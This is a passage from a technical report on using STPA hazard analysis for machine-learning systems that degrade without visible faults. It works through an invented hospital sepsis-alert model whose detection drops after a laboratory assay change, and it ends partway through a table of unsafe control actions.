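# Hazard analysis for machine-learning systems that degrade without visible faults: STPA and CAST

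## Why a machine-learning system can cause harm with no component broken

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm. Engineers developed its older techniques for electromechanical equipment, mostly to find parts that could break. Two newer methods focus on inadequate control, meaning decisions or commands that are wrong, late or never given, often because whoever is responsible for them misunderstands the situation. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) before any harm occurs and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) after an incident. Both methods are based on an account of accidents by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

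A learned model (a program that takes its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote) can start making worse decisions without any component breaking. The servers stay up, the data arrive on time, and the software computes exactly what it did on the day it was installed. Silent degradation is this drop in decision quality while the system's components keep running and reporting as specified.

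### Hazards without faults

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their STPA handbook, define a loss as any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as death, injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. In their nuclear plant example, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers control the release. Whether it kills anyone also depends on the wind and on who lives nearby, which the engineers do not control.

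The terms "fault" and "failure" come from a different tradition, dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault, such as a bug, as the cause of an error, which is a wrong piece of the system's internal state. The error causes a failure once it reaches the service that users receive. A service fails when it departs from its specification, but also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The paper calls a failure "unsignaled" when no detecting mechanism reports the loss of function. By these definitions, a model that misses more and more sick patients without any alert has failed. Hazard analysts often use "failure" more narrowly, to mean that a component no longer does what its specification requires, and this report uses the narrower sense from here on.

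Even the narrow sense is hard to apply to a learned component. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of such a component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For an input unlike any of the examples, the correct output may not be specified anywhere, so the model would have no specification to violate.

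A hazard can arise without a fault in any single part, as cases collected by Leveson and Thomas show. On the Mars Polar Lander, sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded, which was expected, but the software requirements omitted this behaviour. The software processed the false signals as a landing and shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. Avizienis and colleagues would call the missing requirement a fault, but testing the legs and the software against their own specifications would not have revealed it.

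### A sepsis alert with invented numbers

The running example is an invented hospital with invented numbers. It admits 10,000 patients a month, of whom 200 have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. A model estimates each patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results and sends an alert when the estimate is high. It flags 80% of the septic patients (160 people) and 10% of the other 9,800 (980 people). Staff therefore receive 1,140 alerts a month, and 40 septic patients trigger no alert.

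Then the laboratory replaces its assay (the chemical test) for one of the blood markers the model uses. The new assay agrees with the old one in the normal range but reads lower at the high concentrations common in sepsis. The laboratory has checked the new assay, reissued the reference range that doctors see beside each result, and done everything its procedures require. The model still uses the old scale, so it now flags 55% of septic patients and, as before, 10% of the rest.

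| Per month | Old assay | New assay |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 160 | 110 |
| Septic patients missed | 40 | 90 |
| False alerts | 980 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,140 | 1,090 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14.0% | 10.1% |

Missed cases more than double while the alert count falls by 4.4%. If admissions rose by 4.6% in the same month, the count would return to 1,140 and a chart of alerts would show a flat line.

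No component in this example is broken. The assay measures correctly, the interface puts the value in the right field, the model evaluates the same function as last month, and the alerts it generates reach the ward. Yet fifty more septic patients a month get no alert, which is enough to cause a death when the ward is busy and the infection progresses quickly.

### The forms of silent degradation

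A model learns from pairs of inputs *x* (here vital signs and laboratory values) and correct answers *y* (sepsis or no sepsis). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review on monitoring deployed models, distinguishes two ways that data can shift away from the training data. In data drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(*x*), changes. For example, the hospital might open a cancer ward and admit patients whose blood counts differ from those in the training set. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answers, P(*y* | *x*), changes, so the same readings indicate a different risk of sepsis.

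The new assay causes both data drift, because high readings become rarer, and concept drift, because a mid-range reading becomes a more serious sign than it used to be. These terms classify changes by their statistics and don't identify the cause, which the hospital would have to deal with.

Drift can cause harm even when the training data included every kind of case. The National Academies explain that statistical learning achieves low average error partly by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so the error rate rises when rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used for military veterans or people in rural areas.

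Changes in upstream data are a separate category because they usually result from decisions. Someone switches a supplier, recodes a field or changes a unit, often for good reasons, in a department that may not know the model exists. The assay is an example.

Harm can also start in the training data, when a model learns to predict a proxy label, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals installed, performed poorly in several external validations. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists among the likely reasons the model's comparison against non-clinical outcome labels and its use of antibiotics as a predictor. An order for antibiotics suggests that a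 doctor already suspects infection, so a model that relies on it can score well in testing and then alert staff to infections they already suspect. A weak proxy is a defect from the start, and it leads to degradation when the proxy and the real target move further apart, for instance because record-keeping habits change.

Models can also alter the data they are later trained on. Wong and colleagues count a patient as septic, by standard clinical criteria, when organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. In practice, "suspected" means that staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both makes the patient more likely to be recorded as a case. But if the early antibiotics stop the illness before organ function worsens, a correct alert is recorded as a false alarm. A model retrained on such records learns the effects of its own alerts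 as well as the signs of sepsis. Wong and colleagues saw no shift in recorded sepsis rates after four health systems moved to the model's second version. This is only mildly reassuring, because the first version was already sending alerts, so the comparison has no alert-free baseline.

### How much deployed models decay

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. They used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021 and flagged the top tenth of scores as high risk, as several of the administration's programmes do. The share of flagged patients who were admitted or died within 90 days, known as the positive predictive value, fell from 18.3% to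 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,288 additional false positives.

Counting flags could not have revealed this, because a percentile cutoff always flags the top tenth of veterans. The published true and false positives add up to 9.99% in both the first year and the last.

The cause is less clear than the decline. Kolla and colleagues found marked shifts in 19 input variables, including laboratory values and measures of how much care patients used, but retraining the model without those variables did not reduce the drift. The outcome had also become rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the share of true cases that the score caught hardly changed (about 48% at both ends of the period). If a fixed tenth of patients is flagged and the score catches a constant share *s* of true cases, the positive predictive value is *s* times the prevalence divided by 0.10, so it falls in proportion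 to prevalence. The lower prevalence accounts for nearly all of the drop. A flagged patient was therefore less likely to be a true case, which is a real loss of quality for offices that use the flag to judge whether high-risk veterans are getting palliative care.

There was no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The decline came with the outcomes of 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, so decay can be sudden. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the related argument that abrupt swings in reliability can matter as much as a lower average.

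Testing before deployment will often miss all this, because the usual test set comes from the same period as the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026) avoids this problem by training models on all data up to a given date and testing them on earlier and later periods. The effect also occurs outside medicine. In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025), every model tested across five programming tasks performed worse in deployment than in training, relative to a predictor that always makes the best choice. The deployment workloads differed from the training ones, so the result shows what drift does but provides little evidence of how often it occurs.

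A model's performance can drop when it is used at a new site, just as it can over time. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a 2026 appraisal of models that predict antibiotic resistance, cites one well-conducted study in which a related measure fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on data from elsewhere. The appraisal also found only one study that had measured drift prospectively, and that study detected drift. The second Epic model did better, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems. But the score at which it caught 60% of septic patients, on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. A hospital that adopted another's higher threshold would lose true alerts without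 getting an error message.

Model performance does not always decay steeply. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026), a study of a model that predicts death after surgery, found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC, with performance still high. The patients differed from the original training group, so the fall combines the effects of time and a new population. The evidence suggests that decay is common, uneven and hard to predict from the outside.

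Degradation without a visible fault is hard for the team running the system to detect, because the correct answers often arrive late or never. Teams therefore monitor the inputs and predictions instead, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* describes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) warns that this indirect monitoring can miss clinically important drift.

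### Where the older methods would look

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is still among the basic tools of safety-critical design, according to the National Academies. Analysts list the components, ask how each could fail, and work out what each failure would do to the system. For the hospital's laboratory analyser, the entries might be "no result", "late result" and "wrong result", and the new assay produces none of these. The model's entry is more relevant, since a careful team would write "misses a septic patient" and note the severe consequences. But the model was already missing 40 patients a month when the hospital accepted it, so a miss is a known property of the component, and any 20% miss rate given in the table holds only for the old assay.

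Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as "septic patient gets no timely treatment", and works down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of basic events that could produce it. On one branch, no alert arrives because the server is down, data are missing, or the model scored the patient too low. The analyst could write "assay changed since training" under the last of these, but the method doesn't prompt them to. Basic events are normally failures with probabilities attached, and a laboratory's decision to buy a different assay is not a failure and has no probability attached.

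Fault trees can be extended to cover harm that occurs with no component broken, though. Zeller's 2023 Siemens case study, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, adds an event type called a deficiency, which combines a component's weakness with the conditions that expose it. Zeller tried the extended trees on a small rover that detects pedestrians with a neural network, and reports that they showed where safeguards were missing. He cannot yet assign a probability to a deficiency.

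Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes closest to catching the assay problem. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than" to each flow in a design, and asks what would follow if the flow deviated from the design intent in that way. "Less", applied to the blood marker, nearly describes this case. Whether the team finds the problem depends on how it has written down the intent. The new assay deviates from "marker value on the scale the model learned" but not from "marker value, accurate within the laboratory's limits".

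Leveson and Thomas trace the weakness of all three methods to decomposition. Each method splits a system into parts or chains of events, analyses them separately, and combines the results. This works if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as in the whole system, and have no feedback loops. Assigning probabilities to the events also assumes that failures are random, which Leveson and Thomas deny for software and people. The hospital violates several of these conditions. The assay passed its checks in isolation, and the alerts feed back into the records that the next model will learn from.

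The argument comes from the developers of a rival method and proves less in this case than it might seem to. FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP could each record the assay change, but only if the analyst has already thought of it.

### Harm without malfunction in ISO 21448

Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Their older standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. An emergency braking system can fully satisfy it and still brake hard on a motorway because it mistakes a road sign for a car. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to address hazards of this kind. The introduction to ISO (2022) describes them as especially relevant to functions that use machine learning.

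The central term is functional insufficiency, which has two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers asked for, such as an incomplete rule for how much distance a cruise control should keep. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. Either kind can cause no harm until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it and leads to hazardous behaviour. A note to the definition of a triggering condition allows for several conditions that arise gradually, so the term can cover drift.

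The standard applies only to road vehicles, but its terms fit the hospital case well. The change of assay is the triggering condition. The insufficiency is in the specification, because nobody had stated which assay the model's inputs must come from.

ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which is roughly the view that follows from Avizienis and colleagues' broad definition of a fault. It has a separate standard for them, ISO 21448, for a practical reason: an engineer who follows ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for departures from it, and so has no occasion to ask whether the intention was good enough. ISO 21448 covers that question, and its bibliography includes the STPA handbook.

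### STAMP and the control loop

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate. Causes include broken parts, wrong requirements, misleading information and unsafe interactions between parts that all work. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, aircraft would converge on the same few airports at five in the afternoon, and they would need air traffic control to keep them apart even if every aircraft worked perfectly.

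STAMP is a theory, and STPA and CAST are the methods that apply it. They were developed in the 2000s and early 2010s. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) cites a system-theoretic hazard analysis of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System from June 2006, and attributes the division into one theory and two methods to Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The STPA handbook followed in March 2018, when a companion volume for CAST was still only planned.

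The basic unit of analysis is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, applies control actions to a process and receives feedback about its state. The controller uses this feedback and other information to form a process model, its picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm uses that model to select the next action. Thomas's diagrams use the same loop for a flight crew and for an autopilot. A controller can therefore reason flawlessly and still cause harm if its process model is wrong.

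At least two such pictures are wrong in the hospital. The alert model determines whether the ward is alerted to a patient, and since the assay changed it has underestimated the risk for exactly those patients whose marker is high. The people above it decide whether to keep the model running, retrain it or switch it off. Suppose their only regular feedback is the monthly number of alerts. When it falls from 1,140 to 1,090, they conclude that the model is working much as before and leave it on.

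## Defining the hazards and drawing the control structure

STPA has four steps. The analyst states what the system must avoid, draws its control structure, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause them. The first two steps produce only a page of definitions and a diagram, but in the last two the analyst considers only what is on that page. If the laboratory is missing from the diagram, the analyst will probably miss the change of assay.

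### Losses and the system boundary

In Leveson and Thomas's method, the analyst first lists the system's stakeholders, asks what each of them values, and turns each value into a loss. A loss doesn't mention components or causes, so the analyst writes "a patient dies" rather than "a patient dies because of a missed alert". The team also records any losses it has decided to leave out.

The hospital's list could be short:

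- L-1: A patient dies or suffers injury.
- L-2: A patient goes without care that they should have had.
- L-3: Clinicians lose time that other patients need.

L-2 covers the septic patient who gets treatment hours late and recovers anyway. In a real project, described in *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Their list of losses is similar to the hospital's but also includes patient privacy and the doctor's credibility. The hospital leaves those two out because a drop in the model's detection rate has little effect on privacy and affects credibility mainly through the other losses.

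Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. The analyst chooses where the system ends, and Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. In the sepsis example, the system includes the ward staff and the care they give, the alert model, the laboratory, the vendor that built the model, and a hospital committee that approves the model and can withdraw it. The number of septic patients who arrive and the speed of their infections are outside the system.

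### Hazards as conditions of the whole system

A hazard must be a state of the whole system, and Leveson and Thomas add that it must be a state to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify because aircraft are meant to fly. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it doesn't specify the unsafe condition, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards.

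Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation standards" becomes "aircraft must meet minimum separation standards". Another form of constraint states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. If two aircraft come too close, the violation must be detected and a collision prevented. Neither form specifies a solution, because naming a particular warning device this early could rule out better ones.

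Analysts can also split a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. For an aircraft that might hit something on the ground, the answer is deceleration, acceleration and steering. For a septic patient who might go untreated, staff must recognise the sepsis and start treatment in time.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: Patients with sepsis stay untreated past the clinical time limit | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: Patients with sepsis must start treatment within three hours of first meeting the clinical criteria |
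| H-1.1: Wards rely on alerts that miss more septic patients than the hospital has accepted | L-1, L-2 | SC-1.1: Alerts must flag at least 75% of septic patients |
| H-1.2: Treatment starts late after staff have recognised sepsis | L-1, L-2 | SC-1.2: Treatment must start within one hour of recognition |
| H-2: Patients without sepsis stay on antibiotics for it | L-1 | SC-2: Patients without sepsis must come off these antibiotics within 48 hours |
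| H-3: Patients who need urgent care wait while staff attend to patients who do not | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-3: Patients who need urgent care must see a clinician within 15 minutes, however many alerts are open |
| H-1.1, if it occurs anyway | L-1, L-2 | SC-4: The hospital must detect it and ensure that staff recognise sepsis by other means |

The list of hazards excludes "the model is inaccurate" because that describes one component, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming component-level causes at this stage makes it easy to overlook others. Septic patients can go untreated while the model works as well as it ever did. Even with the old assay, 86% of alerts were false, and staff who have learned to ignore alerts will treat patients late.

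The hazard also depends on how much a ward relies on the model. Suppose nurses on one ward still screen every patient by hand each shift, while another ward stopped its screening rounds when it began using the model. A detection rate of 55% might delay no patients on the first ward but many on the second. H-1.1 therefore combines the detection rate with the ward's reliance on the model.

In the aviation examples, two aircraft either keep their minimum separation or they don't, but the sepsis model missed some patients from the start. If any inaccuracy counted as a hazard, the hospital would be in a hazardous state for as long as the model was installed. H-1.1 avoids this by referring to a level that the hospital has accepted, so someone has to set that level.

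The rule against naming the model in a hazard depends on the system boundary. Rismani and colleagues list a model that misses its performance requirements as a hazard, but with the boundary drawn around model development, where the model is the system's product. For clinical use, their hazards are that the physician misunderstands the output, prescribes antibiotics after a wrong diagnosis, or diagnoses sepsis too late. The last is close to H-1. By the handbook's standard, the physician's misunderstanding is better classed as a cause, because it concerns one controller's view of the situation and leads to harm only through the treatment that follows.

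### The time between hazard and loss

Describing an accident as a chain of events allows for only two states, normal operation and loss, and the change from one to the other is usually sudden. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) argue that the hazardous state between them gives engineers time to act. A system can stay in that state for a long time, for instance because nothing has triggered a bug in the code or because nobody receives an alert. One Google system was in a hazardous state for weeks in 2021 before an outage.

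The wards that depend on the alerts enter H-1.1 on the day the laboratory switches assays. But doctors notice some of the additional patients the alerts miss, and others survive the delay, so the first additional death might not occur for months.

When a death does occur, it may not reveal the problem, because patients with sepsis also died before the switch, some of them without an alert. The hospital therefore can't rely on losses to show that it is in a hazardous state. It has to look for the state itself, using a constraint precise enough to check.

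### A number, a population and a time window

Leveson and Thomas leave the numbers blank in some constraints. For example, an aircraft must decelerate within "TBD seconds" of landing, at a rate of at least "TBD m/s²". The blanks mark the values that engineers need to fill in later. SC-1.1 has a number, 75%, but is incomplete because it doesn't specify which patients or what period that number covers.

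Suppose the laboratory had introduced the new assay only on the cancer ward, which has 20 of the hospital's 200 septic patients a month. Detection there falls from 80% to 55%, so the model flags 11 of the 20 instead of 16. On the other wards it still flags 144 of 180. The rate for the whole hospital is (11 + 144) / 200 = 77.5%, which satisfies SC-1.1, although missed cases on the cancer ward have risen from 4 to 9.

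The hospital's rate is an average of the ward rates, weighted by each ward's share of septic patients. If a ward with share *w* loses *d* percentage points, the average falls by *w* × *d*, which here is 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 points. If detection on the other wards had risen from 80% to 82.8% over the same period, the average would not have moved. The same arithmetic applies to any small group whose data differ from the rest, such as patients on dialysis.

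A minimum for every ward solves this, but each ward has few septic patients, so its results vary by chance. If the model still catches 80% of cases and each case is independent of the others, a ward with 20 septic patients a month will fall below 75% in about one month in five. A committee that investigates every such dip will soon stop doing so. With a minimum of 65%, measured over three months and so over 60 patients, a false breach occurs about once in 500 readings, and a real fall to 55% is detected more than nine times in ten. However, the longer period delays detection. After a fall to 55%, the ward misses five extra septic patients a month, or 15 by the time the first full reading is complete.

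A usable version of SC-1.1 might read, "Alerts must flag at least 75% of septic patients across the hospital in every month, and at least 65% on each ward in every three-month period." The constraint also needs a fixed definition of a septic patient, preferably one the alerts can't influence, since an alert can change who gets recorded as a case.

### How to build a control structure

The controllers with the most authority go at the top of the control structure. Downward arrows represent control actions and upward arrows represent feedback, while other information can travel sideways. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram maps functions rather than equipment, so an alert that passes through three servers is still one arrow. An arrow means only that a channel exists or is planned. The later steps of STPA examine the possibilities that the alert never arrives or that staff ignore it.

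Analysts can derive the arrows from each controller's responsibilities. In the handbook's aircraft example, the brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and it needs wheel-speed readings to keep that up to date. The hospital's committee has to withdraw or replace the model when detection falls below the minimum in SC-1.1. The committee therefore needs to know the detection rate on each ward, which requires a list of confirmed sepsis cases and a record of whether the model flagged each one.

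Falzone and Treynor Sloss give a checklist that goes back to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. The committee has a goal and can switch the machine-learning model off. But the monthly alert count doesn't show the detection rate, so the committee's understanding of how well the model works dates from the original approval.

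Writing down how each controller decides also helps. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) describe a controller that returns a software service to its previous version if the service is producing errors and the errors correlate with a new release. The rule is sensible for ordinary software, but a committee that followed it would never act on the assay change, because the sepsis model produces no error messages and its version hasn't changed.

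### Two loops around the sepsis model

The hospital's control structure has two coupled loops. In the operating loop, which takes hours to complete, the model alerts the ward's clinicians, who examine and treat the patient. The treatment changes the patient's condition and therefore the next readings.

The upkeep loop acts on the model itself. The committee approves the model, sets the score at which it sends an alert, and can withdraw it, while the vendor's developers retrain it and release new versions. This loop takes months. The two loops are coupled because the model that issues alerts in the operating loop is the controlled process in the upkeep loop, and because the evidence of how well the model works comes from the wards. The delays below, like the rest of the example, are invented.

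| From and to | What is sent | Owner | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating loop** | | | |
| Patient to model | Vital signs, laboratory results | Ward nurses, laboratory | Up to 4 hours for vital signs, about 1 hour for a blood test |
| Model to clinicians | Alert | Hospital IT department | Under a minute |
| Clinicians to patient | Tests, antibiotics, fluids | Treating doctor | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
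| Patient to clinicians | Symptoms, bedside observations | Ward nurses | Up to 4 hours |
| **Upkeep loop** | | | |
| Committee to model | Approval, alert threshold, withdrawal | Committee chair | Up to a month, or a day in an emergency |
| Developers to model | Retrained versions | Vendor | 6 to 12 months |
| Model to committee | Number of alerts | Hospital IT department | Up to a month |
| Wards to committee | Confirmed sepsis cases, flagged or not | Nobody | Never arrives |
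| Committee to developers | Performance requirements, requests to retrain | Committee chair | Up to a month |
| Developers to committee | Test results for a new version | Vendor | With each release |
| Laboratory to committee and developers | Notice of a change of assay | Nobody | Never arrives |

Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose a safe action, or feedback may go to people who can't act on it. The hospital has both problems. Nurses find septic patients who triggered no alert, but the nurses can't change the threshold. The committee that can change it doesn't hear about those patients.

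Both rows without an owner describe information rather than commands. This fits Falzone and Treynor Sloss's report that, in the systems they have analysed, people often understand the feedback path less well than the control path.

The delays matter because the model misses 50 extra patients a month while the information is on its way. Suppose the hospital fills the gap by having the wards report confirmed cases every month. Collecting the data takes a month, reviewing the records takes six weeks, and the next committee meeting may be another month away. In those three and a half months, 175 more septic patients have gone without an alert. A notice from the laboratory before the switch could have kept that number close to zero, provided the committee understood what the notice meant for the model.

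Google's engineers found a similar gap in a system without a learned model at its centre. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) analyses software that copies road closures from an outside supplier onto Google Maps. One program compared each new list of closures with the previous one and passed on the differences. If a closure failed to reach the map, the next comparison showed no difference, so the program never tried again. Every component worked as designed, but the program had no feedback about what the map showed. The hazard, "Google Maps is out of sync with 3rd Party Closures", covers this case because it describes the whole service. Klein and colleagues also put the engineering team in the diagram, above the programs whose logic it updates, so their system has an upkeep loop too.

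### Whether an advisory model is a controller

If the vendor sells the sepsis model as decision support and doctors may disregard its alerts, it is unclear whether an alert is a control action or feedback.

A doctor's right to overrule a model doesn't settle whether the model's alerts are control actions or feedback. Leveson and Thomas tie control to purposeful decisions and to authority. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but the pilot does not control it. By this standard, an alert that a doctor is free to accept or ignore is feedback. But Leveson and Thomas also hold that a controller need not always be obeyed. Air traffic control remains a controller even though pilots may disobey it when safety requires it.

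Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams for the premature babies' warning system. In one, physicians can choose whether to use the system, so they are at the top and receive its alarms as feedback. In the other, the hospital requires them to use it, so the system is above them as a controller. Neither diagram had yet been tested, because the Dutch hospital was running the model only for research and not showing its output to clinicians.

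Many hospitals will probably have a control structure somewhere between the two diagrams. If managers audit the alerts that doctors dismiss, doctors have little freedom to ignore the model's advice. A ward that has stopped screening patients by hand also relies on the model when it raises no alert, because a patient without an alert may get no early examination.

Leveson and Thomas believe that confusing the two kinds of arrow rarely affects the results, because a later step examines missing and delayed feedback. That is true if the team does the later step thoroughly. Treating the model as a controller makes the team ask sooner, and for each context separately, when a missing alert would lead to a hazard. This is the safer choice for the sepsis example because the new assay causes missing alerts.

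### What a narrow boundary leaves out

Analysts have good reasons to narrow the boundary, since a wide one means more work. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, warns that even a narrow system can lead to an extensive analysis. It suggests that beginners leave out special operations such as maintenance, or analyse them separately. Berger also advises teams to make such cuts consciously and to consult people who know the system, because taking a case out of its context can make the analysis invalid.

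Leaving out maintenance may be reasonable for the autonomous work machines Berger has in mind, but for a learned model it would remove the entire upkeep loop. The remaining diagram would show a model, a ward and a patient, but no one who could notice that the model had got worse.

Leaving only the data suppliers outside the system boundary does damage that is harder to see. If the laboratory is outside, its choice of assay becomes part of the environment, like the wind around a nuclear plant. The analyst can still assume the worst about the incoming data, but can't make the laboratory responsible for announcing changes. The model's developers may feel that they have no control over the laboratory, but the hospital's management does, which is a reason to draw the boundary around what the hospital controls.

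The sepsis study by Rismani and colleagues shows that drawing several boundaries can still leave a gap. Their adaptation of STPA, called PHASE, extends the control structure to model development, and they analysed data collection, model development and clinical use separately. This revealed hazards that an analysis of the ward alone could miss, such as training data with features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. But the data collection analysis covers only how the training set was made. In the clinical use analysis, the laboratory appears as the recipient of blood culture orders. None of the three control relationships examined there concerns how the laboratory measures, so a later change of assay would be outside every boundary.

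If the analyst leaves out the vendor, the diagram contains no one who can retrain the model or who knows which assay its training data came from. The hospital can still move the threshold or switch the model off. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed patients but cause more false alerts, moving the hospital from H-1 towards H-3. The vendor can be a single box at first, since Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with an abstract structure and adding detail later. Even one box lets the analyst ask what the vendor must tell the hospital, and when.

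## Finding unsafe control actions in the model's outputs and its upkeep

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. In STPA's third step, the analyst works out when each control action in the control structure would be unsafe. For the hospital, this covers both the alerts the model sends to the wards and the decisions to keep, replace or withdraw the model.

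### Four types of unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't provide the action, and its absence leads to a hazard.
- The controller provides the action, and this leads to a hazard.
- The action would have been safe, but it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long.

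The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, such as braking. If a designer replaces continuous braking with separate "start" and "stop" commands, the analyst still finds braking that ends too soon, but classifies it as a "stop" command that comes too early.

Providing an action can also be unsafe because the amount or direction is wrong, as when an aircraft brakes too weakly on landing or harder on one side. The committee can make this kind of error when it chooses the alert threshold. If the threshold is too high, the model misses septic patients, and if it is too low, false alerts take up the staff's time.

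Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". However, Thomas (2013) reports in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that early applications of STPA had no heading for actions applied too long. The heading was added in 2011, after his more systematic search found cases that earlier analyses had missed. Even with a complete list of types, the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which an action would be unsafe.

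### The five parts of a UCA

In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples of an unsafe control action (UCA), an aircraft's automatic brake unit provides the brake command during a normal take-off. The UCA's five parts are a source (the brake unit), a type (provides), a control action (the brake command), a context (during a normal take-off) and a link to a hazard (slowing down when it is too late to abort). In his 2020 slides, Thomas counts only the first four as parts and treats the hazard link as traceability, but the content is the same.

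Most of the work in writing a UCA is specifying the context, because engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context. Leveson and Thomas want the context to describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "The brake unit brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" breaks this rule because it includes the false belief, which is a cause of the UCA and belongs in the next step. "The brake unit brakes, resulting in a collision" is also wrong because it gives a result instead of the context.

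A UCA stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. An aircraft may have backup brakes, but they might fail when needed, and nobody would deliberately design the main brakes to rely on them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) also leaves mitigations out at this stage.

Published UCAs do not always meet this standard. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) lists ten for a motorway driving system. In one, the system fails to steer or change speed "during unplanned situations while driving". In another, it steers or changes speed unnecessarily while following its planned path. An engineer can't test for an "unplanned situation" without knowing which situations count, and calling an action "unnecessary" doesn't explain what made it wrong. The paper reports 13 system-level hazards but doesn't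 link any of the ten UCAs to them. The list is partial and the results are preliminary, so the full analysis may be more precise.

For a learned system, the source of a control action is usually the whole model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, found that no study it covered had modelled anything smaller than an entire component. The survey treats this as a gap, but it is the right level of detail for the hospital, since the wards receive alerts from the model as a whole.

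### A UCA table for the hospital

The table below covers two control actions. The first is the model's alert, which stays open on the patient's record until the model or a clinician closes it. The second is the committee's decision to withdraw the model or have it retrained. The vendor does the retraining, but at this level of detail both options take the current version out of use.

| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Too early, too late, out of order | Stopped too soon, applied too long |
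|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model raises an alert** | UCA-1: Model does not raise an alert for a patient with sepsis that no clinician has recognised [H-1] | UCA-2: Model raises an alert for a patient with a fever but no sepsis [H-2]<br>UCA-3: Model raises an alert for a patient without sepsis while others need urgent care [H-3] | UCA-4: Model raises an alert more than two hours after a patient with unrecognised sepsis first meets the clinical criteria [H-1] | UCA-5: Model closes an alert before a clinician has examined a patient with sepsis [H-1]<br>UCA-6: Model keeps an alert open after a doctor has ruled out sepsis, while others need urgent care [H-3] |
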